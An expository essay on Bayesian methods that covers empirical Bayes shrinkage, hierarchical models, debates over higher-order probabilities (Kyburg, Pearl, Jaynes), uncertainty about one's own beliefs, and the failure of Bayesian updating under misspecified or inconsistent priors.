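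Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the formula to predict 18 major-league players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 times at bat. After rescaling the averages to give each an error variance of about 1, they found $S$ to be about 19, so the estimates moved 79% of the way towards the overall average. Thurman Munson's early average was .178, which the formula raised to a forecast of .244, and he went on to hit .316. On the rescaled figures, the total squared error was 5.01 for the shrunken forecasts and 17.56 for the raw averages. The shrunken forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

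Roberto Clemente, who had started at .400, had no influence on how Munson hit, yet his hits raised Munson's forecast. This seems less odd if the other players are seen as evidence about the population Munson comes from. The 45 at-bats are a small sample, and most of the differences between the players at that stage were luck.

Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. The formula predicted .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because he was known to be an exceptional hitter. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, traces shrinkage to the judgement that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that their labels give no information about which mean is larger. But a baseball fan who saw Clemente's name would have expected his mean to be higher than most. When Efron and Morris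 limited how far any forecast could move from the player's own average, Clemente's forecast rose to .334 and the total error fell a little further.

Estimates for groups with less data should shrink more. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to the rate expected from the ages of the people tested. The highest recorded figure, 0.293, had a standard error of 0.304, and the estimate for that city dropped to 0.035. The second-highest, 0.214, had a standard error of only 0.039, so the estimate for that city dropped only to 0.192 and became the highest.

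### Using the same tosses twice

Choosing a prior by looking at the data seems to be a contradiction in terms, and it is also open to Lindley's complaint about using the same data twice.

The coin from the first section shows the error in its crudest form. Seven heads in ten tosses turned Beta(1,1) into Beta(8,4). If the reasoner then uses Beta(8,4) as the prior for the same ten tosses, Bayes' rule gives Beta(15,7). The mean rises from 0.667 to 0.682 and the standard deviation falls from 0.131 to 0.097 without any new tosses. Beta(15,7) would be the correct posterior after fourteen heads in twenty tosses. If the reasoner keeps reusing the data, the mean approaches 0.7 and the standard deviation approaches zero, so the reasoner approaches certainty about the coin's bias from only ten tosses.

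Empirical Bayes can produce the same result in one step. *Can you use data to choose your prior?* (2023), a statistics blog post, considers a single measurement $X$ with error variance 1 and a normal prior whose mean and variance can both be chosen freely. The probability of the data is highest when the prior mean equals $X$ and the prior variance is zero. The posterior is then also a single point, so the statistician is certain that the true value is $X$. Likewise, with one coin and a free choice of beta prior, seven heads in ten tosses would lead to certainty that the chance of heads is 0.7.

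The post concludes that data can't choose a prior, and that empirical Bayes works only when someone has restricted the candidate priors beforehand. It proposes reserving the word "prior" for what precedes the data and describing the rest as a larger model containing a mixture of priors, though it calls this a matter of semantics. The restriction matters whatever one calls it, because it is the part of the model that doesn't come from the data.

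### Why the full layered model counts each datum once

In a full layered model, the data from bag $i$ also seem to do two jobs. They help to determine $\eta$, the hyperparameters of the population, and they update $\theta_i$, the contents of the bag. To see that this is not double counting, take the joint posterior for both unknowns:

$$p(\theta_i, \eta \mid D) = p(\eta \mid D)\;p(\theta_i \mid D_i, \eta).$$

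Bayes' rule gives each factor on the right. Up to a constant, the product is

$$\Big[p(\eta)\,p(D_i \mid \eta)\prod_{j\neq i} p(D_j \mid \eta)\Big] \times \frac{p(D_i \mid \theta_i)\,p(\theta_i \mid \eta)}{p(D_i \mid \eta)}.$$

The term $p(D_i \mid \eta)$ appears in the bracket, where the draws from bag $i$ help to determine the hyperparameters, and again in the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is

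$$p(\eta)\,\prod_{j\neq i} p(D_j \mid \eta)\;\times\;p(\theta_i \mid \eta)\;\times\;p(D_i \mid \theta_i),$$

in which the data from bag $i$ appear once. The other bags supply the prior for bag $i$, and its own draws then update that prior in the ordinary way.

In empirical Bayes, the data from bag $i$ influence $\hat\eta$, and no denominator cancels that influence. Computing $\hat\eta$ from only the other bags would avoid this. But *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes that including a case's own data in the estimate makes the forecast for that case more accurate, so using the data in both places is not harmful in itself. The larger problem is that the statistician treats $\hat\eta$ as known, and leaving out bag $i$ would not fix that.

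The chapter gives a correction for the James–Stein case. Take a new case with measurement $y_0$, a known prior mean of zero, and $N$ other cases from which to estimate $B$. The plug-in variance is $1-\hat B$, and a better approximation is

$$(1-\hat B) + \frac{2}{N-2}\,\big(\hat B\,y_0\big)^2.$$

The extra term accounts for uncertainty about how much to shrink, which matters most for cases far from the centre. In the baseball data, a player as far above the average as Clemente needs an interval about 1.6 times as wide as the plug-in interval. The extra term approaches zero as $N$ grows.

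With enough groups, then, the shortcut gives nearly the same answers as the full calculation. Polson and colleagues give the example of William DuMouchel's method for screening reports of drug side effects, which drug regulators have used for two decades. Each combination of a drug and a side effect is a group, and there are enough of these, thousands in all, to estimate the hyperparameters precisely. *Bayes and Empirical Bayes* proves more generally that, under certain regularity conditions, as data accumulate, empirical Bayes selects the hyperparameters that someone who knew the truth would select.

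### Few groups, and an estimated spread of zero

*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) uses a smaller example, a 1992 evaluation that scored ten New York hospitals on the outcomes of heart bypass operations. The state average is set to 0, each score has an error variance of about 1, and the best hospital scored 2.05. The squared scores add up to 11.62. If all ten hospitals were equally good, the expected total would be about 10, so the data are only weak evidence that the hospitals differ.

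The table compares three ways of estimating the best hospital's quality, all of which shrink the estimate towards 0. Morris and Lysy report the James–Stein estimate, and the other figures come from applying the formulas to their data. The full calculation uses a flat meta-prior on $A$, which they favour. This prior isn't strictly a probability distribution, because $A$ has no upper limit, but it gives a proper posterior here.

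| Method | Shrinkage | Best hospital | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, maximum likelihood | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Plug-in, James–Stein | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Full layered model | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The maximum-likelihood plug-in gives less than half the uncertainty of the full model. Its standard deviation is calculated as if $A$ were known to be 0.16, which ten scores cannot establish. The two plug-ins also give different results, which illustrates another complaint from Polson and colleagues, that the answer depends on the statistician's choice of estimator even when the data and the likelihood stay the same. With so few groups, the full model's result would also change under a different meta-prior, but the statistician would at least have stated that choice openly.

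If the squared scores had added up to less than 10, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $A$ would have been exactly zero. Under the plug-in prior, all ten hospitals would then be equally good, and each one's posterior would be the state average with a standard deviation of zero. Even if the hospitals did differ, with a true $A$ of 0.5, the estimate would be zero about 24% of the time. Morris and Lysy remark that most doctors would not believe in ten equally effective hospitals. A full layered model with a flat meta-prior would give some probability to both small and larger values of $A$, so it would never put all the probability on zero.

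The James–Stein estimate has a related fault. If the sum had been below 8, the shrinkage factor would have exceeded 1, and the formula would have rated above-average hospitals as below average. Efron and Morris recommend capping the factor at 1. This always lowers the expected error, but a factor of 1 again puts the whole prior at a single point.

Another remedy is to keep the estimated spread away from zero. Stan's *Hierarchical priors*, a guide for users of a statistical programming language, recommends a gamma distribution. Its density falls to zero as the spread does, so zero can no longer be the best-scoring value in a calculation like the one for the hospitals. This works, but the gamma distribution is a prior on a hyperparameter, so using it restores part of the meta-prior that the shortcut left out.

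### Good's compromise

Lindley's own remedy, in a 1981 paper with John Deely, was to put a proper prior on the hyperparameters and do the whole calculation, an approach they called "Bayes empirical Bayes". Good was more relaxed about the shortcut. His 1971 letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, sorts Bayesians by their answers to eleven questions, and the title gives the number of possible combinations. One question is whether a Bayesian should insist on formal Bayesian methods everywhere, allow other methods that do not visibly contradict the axioms of probability, or allow those methods only after finding a rough Bayesian justification. Good chose the second answer, which he called "the Bayes/non-Bayes compromise".

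Good described type II maximum likelihood as the product of a compromise between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. It uses a Bayesian layered model, whose layers Good arranged in a ladder of probability "types", but the statistician estimates the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood, as a frequentist would estimate any fixed unknown number. If the meta-prior is vague, the hyperparameter value that makes the data most probable is also close to the most probable value under the full model.

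Good also endorsed what he called Type II rationality, maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of theorising. On that view, a statistician who would need weeks to do the full calculation might reasonably accept a slightly overconfident answer from the shortcut. This defence weakens as computing gets faster, and for the ten hospitals the full calculation takes only a one-dimensional integral.

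## Whether a probability over probabilities adds anything

Averaging out the top layer of a model, as the full calculation for the ten hospitals does, leaves a set of ordinary probabilities. This raises the question of whether the probabilities of probabilities added anything.

Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1987 workshop paper posted online in 2013, argues that such probabilities add nothing to our understanding of uncertainty. Kyburg, a philosopher, was addressing AI researchers, some of whom wanted to record that they trusted some probabilities more than others. Someone might be almost certain that a coin's chance of heads is one half, but only half confident in their estimate of 0.8 for the chance that a person in a blue suit will choose a blue tie. The probability that another probability is correct, called a second-order probability, seems to capture this difference.

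### The collapse argument

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supported Kyburg's conclusion in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, another paper from the late 1980s posted in 2013. He illustrates the argument with a coin that a notoriously dishonest gambler made in a basement. The reasoner gives a probability of 0.8 to the coin being fair, 0.1 to it being loaded so that heads has a chance of 0.6, and 0.1 to it being loaded so that heads has a chance of 0.4.

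Let $i$ stand for one of these three candidates. Write $PP(i)$ for the probability that candidate $i$ is correct, and $P_i(w)$ for the probability that it gives to an outcome $w$, such as heads. Kyburg's first premise is that the reasoner's own first-order probability must equal the expectation of the candidates:

$$P(w) = \sum_i PP(i)\,P_i(w).$$

For Pearl's coin, the probability of heads is $0.8\times0.5 + 0.1\times0.6 + 0.1\times0.4 = 0.5$.

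Kyburg says that a reasoner who broke this rule would be committed to betting against themselves. If they kept the other numbers but set the probability of heads at 0.55, they would pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. They would also sell three tickets that each pay a dollar if they win: one on "fair and heads" for 40 cents, one on "loaded towards heads, and heads" for 6 cents, and one on "loaded towards tails, and heads" for 4 cents. If the coin lands heads, they collect a dollar on the ticket they bought and pay out a dollar on exactly one of the tickets they sold. If it lands tails, no ticket pays. Either way they lose five cents, because they paid 55 cents for their ticket and received 50 for the other three.

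The second premise is that a choice depends only on this expectation. If act $a$ has utility $U(a,w)$ when the outcome is $w$, then

$$\sum_i PP(i)\sum_w P_i(w)\,U(a,w) = \sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

The left side is the average of the act's values under each candidate. The right side is the act's value calculated from the first-order probabilities alone. The two are always equal, so someone betting on the first toss of the suspect coin should accept the same odds as for a coin known to be fair.

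Kyburg concludes that both orders of probability belong to one joint distribution over pairs of a candidate and an outcome. Summing over the outcomes gives the marginal $PP$, and summing over the candidates gives the marginal $P$. The same method would remove a third layer or a tenth, but it does not settle Leonard Savage's worry about an endless series of layers.

One might object that the two orders of probability are different kinds of thing. If a die is loaded in an unknown way, each $P_i$ describes the die's long-run frequencies, while $PP$ describes a person's beliefs. Kyburg replies that a bet on the tenth roll pays according to that roll's result. The long-run frequency of twos matters to the bettor only as a guide to how strongly to expect a two, so both numbers act as degrees of belief in this calculation, and it makes sense to multiply them.

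### A missing subscript

Kyburg's paper prints the joint distribution as $PP(i)\times P(w)$. This must be a slip, because the equation just before it has $P_i(w)$, and the argument needs

$$P'(i,w) = PP(i)\times P_i(w).$$

The subscript makes no difference to a single bet, since both versions give heads a total probability of 0.5. But without it the reasoner could never learn anything about the coin. The printed formula gives "loaded towards heads, and heads" a probability of $0.1\times0.5 = 0.05$. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability of heads, gives a probability of 0.1 that the coin is loaded towards heads after one head, the same as before the toss. The corrected formula gives 0.06 instead of 0.05, so the probability rises to 0.12.

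Kyburg also says that combining the two orders adds no complexity to the computation if the marginals are independent. That is true, but independence means that tosses carry no information about the coin. He concedes that many joint distributions share the same marginals, so someone who looks only at the marginals may lose information. In Pearl's example, the lost information would be the connection between how the gambler made the coin and how it lands.

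### Two coins at the same odds

Pearl compares the suspect coin with an ordinary one from the street, for which the chance of loading is negligible. His probabilities and Bayes' rule give these results:

| | Ordinary coin | Suspect coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Heads on the second toss, after one head | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| Ten heads in a row | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 716 |
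| Heads on the eleventh toss, after ten heads | 0.500 | 0.543 |

After ten heads, the probability that the suspect coin is loaded towards heads has risen from 0.10 to 0.43. If $\mu$ is the mean of the second-order distribution and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the probability of a second head after a first is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

For the suspect coin the variance is 0.002, which gives 0.504. A bet on one toss depends only on the mean, but a bet on two or more tosses also depends on the spread.

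The collapse argument still holds for longer runs if $w$ stands for the whole run. A reasoner could assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses without mentioning loading. But they could not replace the layer with the single number 0.5, because that number does not determine how their beliefs will change.

The same confusion came up in the LessWrong discussion *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties*. One commenter argued that for a claim that is simply true or false, the probability $p$ already fully expresses how certain one is. The commenter reasoned that evidence changes $p$ through a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, and that this ratio cannot depend on one's certainty. The commenter was right that $p$ is not an input to the ratio, but the ratio comes from the joint distribution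 of claim and evidence, and two joint distributions can give the same $p$ but different ratios. For example, the claim that the eleventh toss will be heads starts at 0.5 for both coins, but ten heads have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the ordinary coin and about 1.19 for the suspect one.

Another commenter said that a reasoner with unlimited memory would carry around $p$ and a table of what $p$ would become after every possible piece of evidence. Someone who knows little about American football might give the Dallas Cowboys a 50% chance of winning, and 75% if a friend who follows the sport predicts a win. If the same friend repeats the prediction, the probability should stay at 75%. If a second friend agrees, the size of the change should depend on how correlated the two friends' predictions are. A full table would be enormous, but for a coin tossed in the ordinary way, a distribution over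 its bias can generate the whole table.

### Uncertainty as sensitivity to other events

Pearl also questioned what a probability of a probability could mean. Watching a coin land shows whether it came up heads, but not whether 0.5 was the correct probability. If the probability is instead a state of mind, a person has only one such state at a time, and it is unclear what it would mean to be uncertain about it.

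Pearl's answer comes from Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who treated all probabilities as degrees of belief. To de Finetti, being unsure of a probability means being aware of other events that could well happen and would change it substantially. The suspect coin's probability is uncertain in this sense because the gambler may have loaded the coin. For a coin from the street, nothing at all likely would move the probability far from one half.

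Pearl works through de Finetti's example of a football match. The team's star player has a 0.6 probability of being suspended, the field has a 0.7 probability of being dry, and the players have a 0.2 probability of getting a promised bonus. If all three go against the team, it has a 0.4 chance of winning, and each favourable event adds 0.1. Averaging over the eight combinations gives a 0.53 probability of winning, with a standard deviation of 0.078.

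A member of the disciplinary committee then confirms that the star will play, and a weather report favours a wet field by a likelihood ratio of four to one. The probability of a win rises to 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063. Pearl could calculate both numbers without a special second-order notation, because suspensions, rain and bonuses are ordinary events and the standard deviation follows from the probabilities he had already given them. He considered this a stronger result than Kyburg's.

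The spread depends on which events one counts, however, and de Finetti warned that a clever choice could produce any spread. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. The probability of heads is then one if the bell rings and zero if it doesn't. Yet learning that the bell exists would not make anyone less sure that the coin's chance of heads is one half. Pearl therefore counts only the direct causes of the event and of whatever one has already observed, and leaves out the event's consequences, such as the bell.

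Even this does not settle the matter, because which causes count depends on how detailed the model is. A model that included the coin's exact position and momentum would make almost every toss predictable, and 0.5 would become an average of individual probabilities near zero or one. A person can say how sure they are of a probability only relative to the causes they choose to consider.

New evidence can also make someone less sure. If the gambler admits to loading the coin but won't say which way, the probability of heads stays at 0.5, but the variance rises from 0.002 to 0.01. Even the run of ten heads raises it slightly, to 0.0026, because the reasoner is now more evenly divided between a fair coin and a loaded one.

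### Jaynes's $A_p$ distribution

The physicist E. T. Jaynes wanted to use second-order distributions to summarise past learning. In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession*, a chapter of his book *Probability Theory* (2003), he imagines a reasoning robot that has to search everything it has learned whenever it meets a new problem. People keep a summary of what they have learned and forget the details, and Jaynes wanted the robot to be able to do the same.

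For any claim $A$, he introduced a set of propositions $A_p$, one for each number $p$ between 0 and 1, with the defining rule

$$P(A \mid A_p, E) = p,$$

where $E$ is any other evidence. In words, given $A_p$, the probability of $A$ is $p$ whatever else one has learned. The robot spreads its probability over these propositions with a density $f(p)$, and its probability for $A$ is the mean:

$$P(A) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp.$$

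The shape of the density shows how easily new evidence will move that probability. In one of Pearl's examples, a defective machine produces coins of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. The first toss has a 0.5 chance of heads. If it lands heads, the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 0.99. If the second toss then lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the chance returns to 0.5 and stays there. In Jaynes's terms, $f$ began with nearly all its weight at 0 and 1 and ended with all of it at one half.

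A 2024 LessWrong post, *the ap distribution*, asks why so few people use the idea, and commenters disagree about whether it is new. One says that statisticians routinely use it under another name, since $A_p$ plays the same role as the statement that a coin's unknown bias $\theta$ equals $p$. The post's author links this to a theorem of de Finetti's. If a reasoner's probabilities for an endless series of tosses don't depend on the order of the results, they must match a model with an unknown bias and some distribution over it. Such a reasoner is therefore committed to second-order probabilities, even if they reject them and assign probabilities only to sequences.

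Another commenter thinks Jaynes made a broader claim, because $A$ need not belong to a series of tosses. It could be the proposition that there is life on Mars, and the density would then summarize a large and varied body of evidence in one curve. Jaynes allowed that this might not always work, and the football example shows how it can fail. Once the friend's prediction had been included in the curve, the curve would not show where the prediction came from, so the robot could not tell that hearing it again adds no new evidence.

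Jaynes's defining rule must exclude some evidence, much as Pearl had to exclude the bell. If $E$ is the news that $A$ is false, the probability of $A$ is zero, and no proposition can keep it at $p$.

### Reasons to keep the second order

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor argued that second-order probabilities describe psychological facts that first-order ones leave out, including how a person's beliefs change. Kyburg discusses Skyrms's treatment of a rule proposed by Richard Jeffrey for cases where experience changes the probability of a claim without making it certain. If a glance in poor light moves the probability of $a$ to $x$, Jeffrey's rule sets the new probability of any other claim $b$ to

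$$P(b \mid a)\,x + P(b \mid \text{not } a)\,(1-x).$$

Skyrms derived this by conditioning on a second-order proposition, "my new probability for $a$ is $x$". The derivation assumes that $a$ has probability $x$ given this proposition, and that the proposition gives no further information about $b$ once one knows whether $a$ is true. Kyburg thought the second assumption reasonable when known statistics connect $a$ and $b$, but not when one is trying to find out how they are connected. He still allowed that splitting a joint distribution into first- and second-order probabilities might make some calculations easier. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kyburg can include in the joint distribution the proposition Skyrms needs about the reasoner's own state of mind.

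Zoltan Domotor and Haim Gaifman built formal systems in which probabilities of probabilities have exact meanings, and Kyburg accepted that such systems distinguish the two orders. Domotor's examples involve more than one person, such as Ann assigning probabilities to what Bob's probability is, which she might not know. In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986, reprinted 2016), Gaifman observes that the experimental sciences now seem mainly to provide knowledge of probabilities. A physicist can be unsure of the chance that an atom will decay within an hour, and can run experiments to find out. These unknowns can be real even if the collapse argument is right, because its conclusion is only that they don't need a separate kind of probability.

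Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, start from the more radical position that a reasoner may have no single first-order probability. They point out that the probability of seven heads in twenty tosses of an unfair coin is undefined until someone specifies how the coin is unfair. One response is to hold a set of probability functions, known as a credal set, but a reasoner who does this can fail to learn from evidence. If the set contains every beta prior, then after seven heads in ten tosses its probabilities of heads on the next toss still range from almost 0 to almost 1.

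To deal with such problems, Hibshman and Weninger add confidences about the members of the set, then confidences about those confidences. Kyburg's first premise constrains a single $P(w)$, and this approach has none. But they also conjecture, with some support from simulations, that if the higher-order sets include every possible probability function, the highest-order confidences converge on a uniform distribution over the original set. They suggest using that distribution as a natural prior. If they are right, one could average over it, and the hierarchy would reduce to a single prior.

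### Asking whether the unknown is in the model

Revising a meta-prior by Bayes' rule is just conditioning, so whether the meta-prior should be updated depends on whether the model includes the unknown and whether that unknown affects the probability of anything the reasoner will observe.

The model of the gambler's coin includes loading and connects it to the tosses, so tosses change the probability of loading whether or not anyone calls this updating a prior. A reasoner who leaves loading out and treats the tosses as independent, each with a 0.5 probability of heads, has nothing to update, and ten heads will not change their forecast. Ten heads also will not change the forecast of a reasoner who follows Kyburg's printed formula, because that model includes loading but does not connect it to the tosses.

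In a harder case from the LessWrong discussion, one participant wanted to express uncertainty about the probability of 0.6 that someone had given to a scientific theory. Another called this a type error unless the uncertainty was about something in the world. For example, the figure might rely on a paper by an apparent expert who has a 10% chance of being a charlatan. The 0.6 could then be a weighted average of 0.65 if she is genuine and 0.15 if she is not, and anything learned about her reliability would be relevant to the theory.

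The first participant replied that people often lack the data to trace all the sources of their uncertainty, so a rough spread around 0.6 may be the best they can manage. The second accepted this as a practical shortcut. The reply is a fair defence of vague hyperpriors, but when a spread has no named source, the reasoner cannot tell from it which evidence should move the figure, or by how much.

### Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

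A statistician who writes down a meta-prior knows what weights it contains and is uncertain about the bag, the coin or the population. When reasoners are unsure of their own present probabilities, it is less obvious that their uncertainty reduces to uncertainty about an ordinary unknown like these.

Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, examined what Kyburg's first premise implies in this case, which is that a person's probability for a claim must be the weighted average of the probabilities they think they might have. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-four chance that their probability of rain is 0.4, and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.6. Their actual probability must then be the average, 0.55, even though they have ruled out having that probability.

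Samet proved that anyone who satisfies this averaging rule must be certain that they know their own probabilities. They can be wrong about this, like the person in the example, who is sure that their probability is either 0.4 or 0.6 and that, whichever it is, they are certain of it. Someone who satisfies the rule cannot recognise that they are in doubt about their own probabilities. Samet also showed that the rule is equivalent to the reflection principle, under which a claim has a probability of $p$ given that one's probability for it is $p$. This rules out thinking "my probability may be 0.6, and if so it is too high".

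Both are consistency conditions on beliefs held at the same moment, not rules for changing beliefs over time. Averaging follows from the ordinary laws of probability when applied to a coin's bias, but applying it to one's own beliefs also assumes that they are well judged.

Some philosophers think that a rational person could not be uncertain about their own probabilities. Soshichi Uchii published a betting argument in 1973 that supports this view. Someone whose probability for a claim is 0.6, but who is only 90% sure of that, would sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if their probability is 0.6. Their probability is 0.6, so they are bound to lose ten cents.

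Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, replies that the same reasoning would make it irrational not to know the result of a coin toss that has already happened out of sight. A person who bets against the actual result will lose because they lack information, not because their probabilities are inconsistent. A sure loss is one that occurs however the bet might turn out, and Uchii considers only the cases in which the person's probability is in fact 0.6.

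Roush follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a disposition to act, and people can be wrong about their own dispositions. In one experiment, people choosing between job applicants favoured some résumés over others that differed only in the racial association of the name. Many people who would choose this way sincerely deny having the beliefs those choices suggest. Skyrms proposed a way to settle bets about one's own beliefs. A person first bets, for a small prize, on how they will bet on a claim, and then bets on the claim itself for a much larger prize. They therefore have little reason to distort the larger bet to win the smaller one.

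A person's present probability can therefore be an unknown in a joint distribution, with their behaviour as evidence about it. But the person must keep the probability they are estimating separate from those they use to estimate it, and cannot simply assume reflection. Roush describes a racketeer's wife who sincerely tells a detective that her husband is just a businessman, although she has begun to suspect otherwise without being able to say why. If she discovered how strong her suspicion was, she would have some reason to think him guilty, because the suspicion responds to things she has noticed. An employer who discovered a bias in their own choices would have no such reason to think less of the applicants they had rejected. Bayes' rule can use either belief as evidence, like an instrument reading, once the model specifies how the belief responds to the facts.

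## Replacing a prior by something other than Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule applies to whatever joint distribution the reasoner supplies, and it does not show whether that distribution was sensible. Some statisticians and economists have therefore proposed ways to decide when to discard the distribution, including its top-level prior, and what to replace it with.

### Where conditioning breaks down

A probability of zero causes two problems. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, because Bayes' rule can only multiply its probability. And if the evidence itself had a probability of zero, the rule requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies a cautious remedy for the second problem. The reasoner keeps a ranked list of priors and updates the top one by Bayes' rule. If something happens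 that had zero probability under that prior, they move down the list to the first prior that gave it a positive probability, and update that one instead. This never conflicts with Bayes' rule, since the reasoner switches priors only when the rule gives no answer.

A more common trouble is a misspecified model, one that gives no probability to the process that in fact produces the data. Conditioning then carries on without any sign of failure. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the data, and define

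$$d(\theta) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\log\frac{q(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)}\right],$$

which measures how far $\theta$ falls short of the truth, per observation, in the log-probability it gives to the data. If $d^*$ is the lowest value that any candidate achieves, then under fairly mild conditions, as Gelman and Shalizi explain,

$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \approx p(\theta)\,\exp\{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)\}.$$

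The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, even if they are far from it. Only the difference $d(\theta)-d^*$ appears in the formula, so any misfit that all candidates share cancels.

The alternating coin from the first section is an example. For a model with independent tosses, $d(\theta)$ is lowest at $\theta = 1/2$. A reasoner who starts from a uniform prior has a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 after a hundred alternating tosses and 0.005 after ten thousand. The reasoner becomes more certain of the coin's bias but never forecasts a toss better than chance.

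If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a reasoner is sure that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After a thousand tosses, it is not unusual to have thirty more heads than tails, which turns even odds into odds of about 190,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6. An equal surplus of tails will later make the reasoner just as sure of 0.4.

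Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) argue in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is misspecified. They conclude that economists are too quick to treat every departure from Bayes' rule as an error.

### Priors that exclude nothing and still fail

For coins and ordinary dice, a prior that leaves nothing out avoids these problems. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) explains that if the number of outcomes is finite and the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, the posterior converges on the truth.

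With infinitely many outcomes, the posterior may not converge on the truth, even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. In 1963 Freedman constructed an example with a die that has a face for every whole number. The true chances follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the prior meets this condition, yet the posterior converges on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 as the rolls accumulate. A neighbourhood here contains the distributions that nearly agree with the truth about the first several faces. Some of these fit very badly on the rare, high-numbered faces, so a prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood and still give too little weight to the distributions that fit well everywhere.

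The reasoner gets no warning of this. Joseph Doob proved that Bayesians assign probability one to their own eventual convergence on the truth. The cases in which they don't converge have a prior probability of zero, even if one of them is the actual case.

A meta-prior does not remove the danger that estimates will fail to converge on the truth. A mixture of finitely many priors that always converge will also converge. But *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) proves that an infinite mixture of such priors can fail, and so can a mixture of one such prior with a single extra distribution. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) considers a layered prior for a statistician who does not know how many of a long list of yes-or-no features affect an outcome. The estimates converge whatever the truth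 is if the priors on the lower layer are normal, but usually fail to converge if those priors are flat.

Bayesians had replied to Freedman's first examples that nobody would use such a prior, so the 1986 paper used one from the statistical literature. The task is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. The prior on the shape is a Dirichlet distribution centred on the Cauchy curve, a bell shape with heavy tails. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate from a large sample is about equally likely to fall a fixed distance above the true value or the same distance below it, whereas the ordinary average of the measurements would converge to the true value.

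This happens because the estimate in these cases is close to the one a statistician would get by assuming Cauchy errors. If every error were exactly +2 or −2, that assumption would give two best-fitting values, 1.73 above the truth and 1.73 below it, and a small surplus of errors in one direction would decide between them, as with the coin whose bias had to be 0.4 or 0.6. Andrew Barron, in a comment printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, blamed the Dirichlet prior, which he considered a poor choice for this problem.

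Diaconis and Freedman thought that a statistician with a sharply defined prior should update it by Bayes' rule and ignore exceptions of zero probability. But most statisticians choose a prior for convenience from many that look equally reasonable, and in problems with many unknowns, arbitrary details of that choice can outweigh any amount of data. Diaconis and Freedman therefore proposed inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each, and revising the prior if a posterior looks unacceptable. This revision comes before the real data, so it does not violate Bayes' rule.

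### One chance in a thousand

For the alternating coin, the problem is easy to fix in advance. Suppose the reasoner gives "alternates" a probability of 0.001, with either side equally likely to come first, and puts the rest on a fair coin. The first toss is uninformative, and each later toss that continues the pattern doubles the odds. After $n$ tosses the odds on alternation are

$$\frac{2^{\,n-1}}{999}.$$

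Alternation becomes the most probable hypothesis at the eleventh toss, and after twenty tosses the odds in its favor are about 525 to 1. If its prior probability were one in a million, this would take only ten more tosses.

Suppose instead that the reasoner first thinks of alternation after the twentieth toss and decides that it "should have had" a prior probability of one in a thousand. The same reasoning would support absurd hypotheses. After any twenty tosses, however irregular, the reasoner could propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order, and a retrospective prior of 0.001 would favour this hypothesis over the fair coin by about 1,050 to 1. There are over a million such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. A reasoner who had divided the 0.001 equally among them before the tosses would still favour the fair coin by 999 to 1, whatever sequence came up.

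A hypothesis added after the tosses therefore deserves only the weight it would have merited before them, perhaps for its simplicity. Bayes' rule cannot supply that weight. The example is good evidence that small priors are enough for hypotheses already on the list, but it doesn't show how to revise the list.

### Checking a model against simulated data

Gelman and Shalizi's comparison of real and simulated data needs no rival model. The replica data sets are the same size as the real data $y$, and the fitted model generates them:

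$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\;p(\theta\mid y)\;d\theta.$$

The statistician then chooses a summary of the data, $T$, and calculates how often a replica is at least as extreme as the real data:

$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\big).$$

A very small value means that the fitted model hardly ever produces data like those observed. (Gelman and Shalizi print a strict inequality, but a count can tie.)

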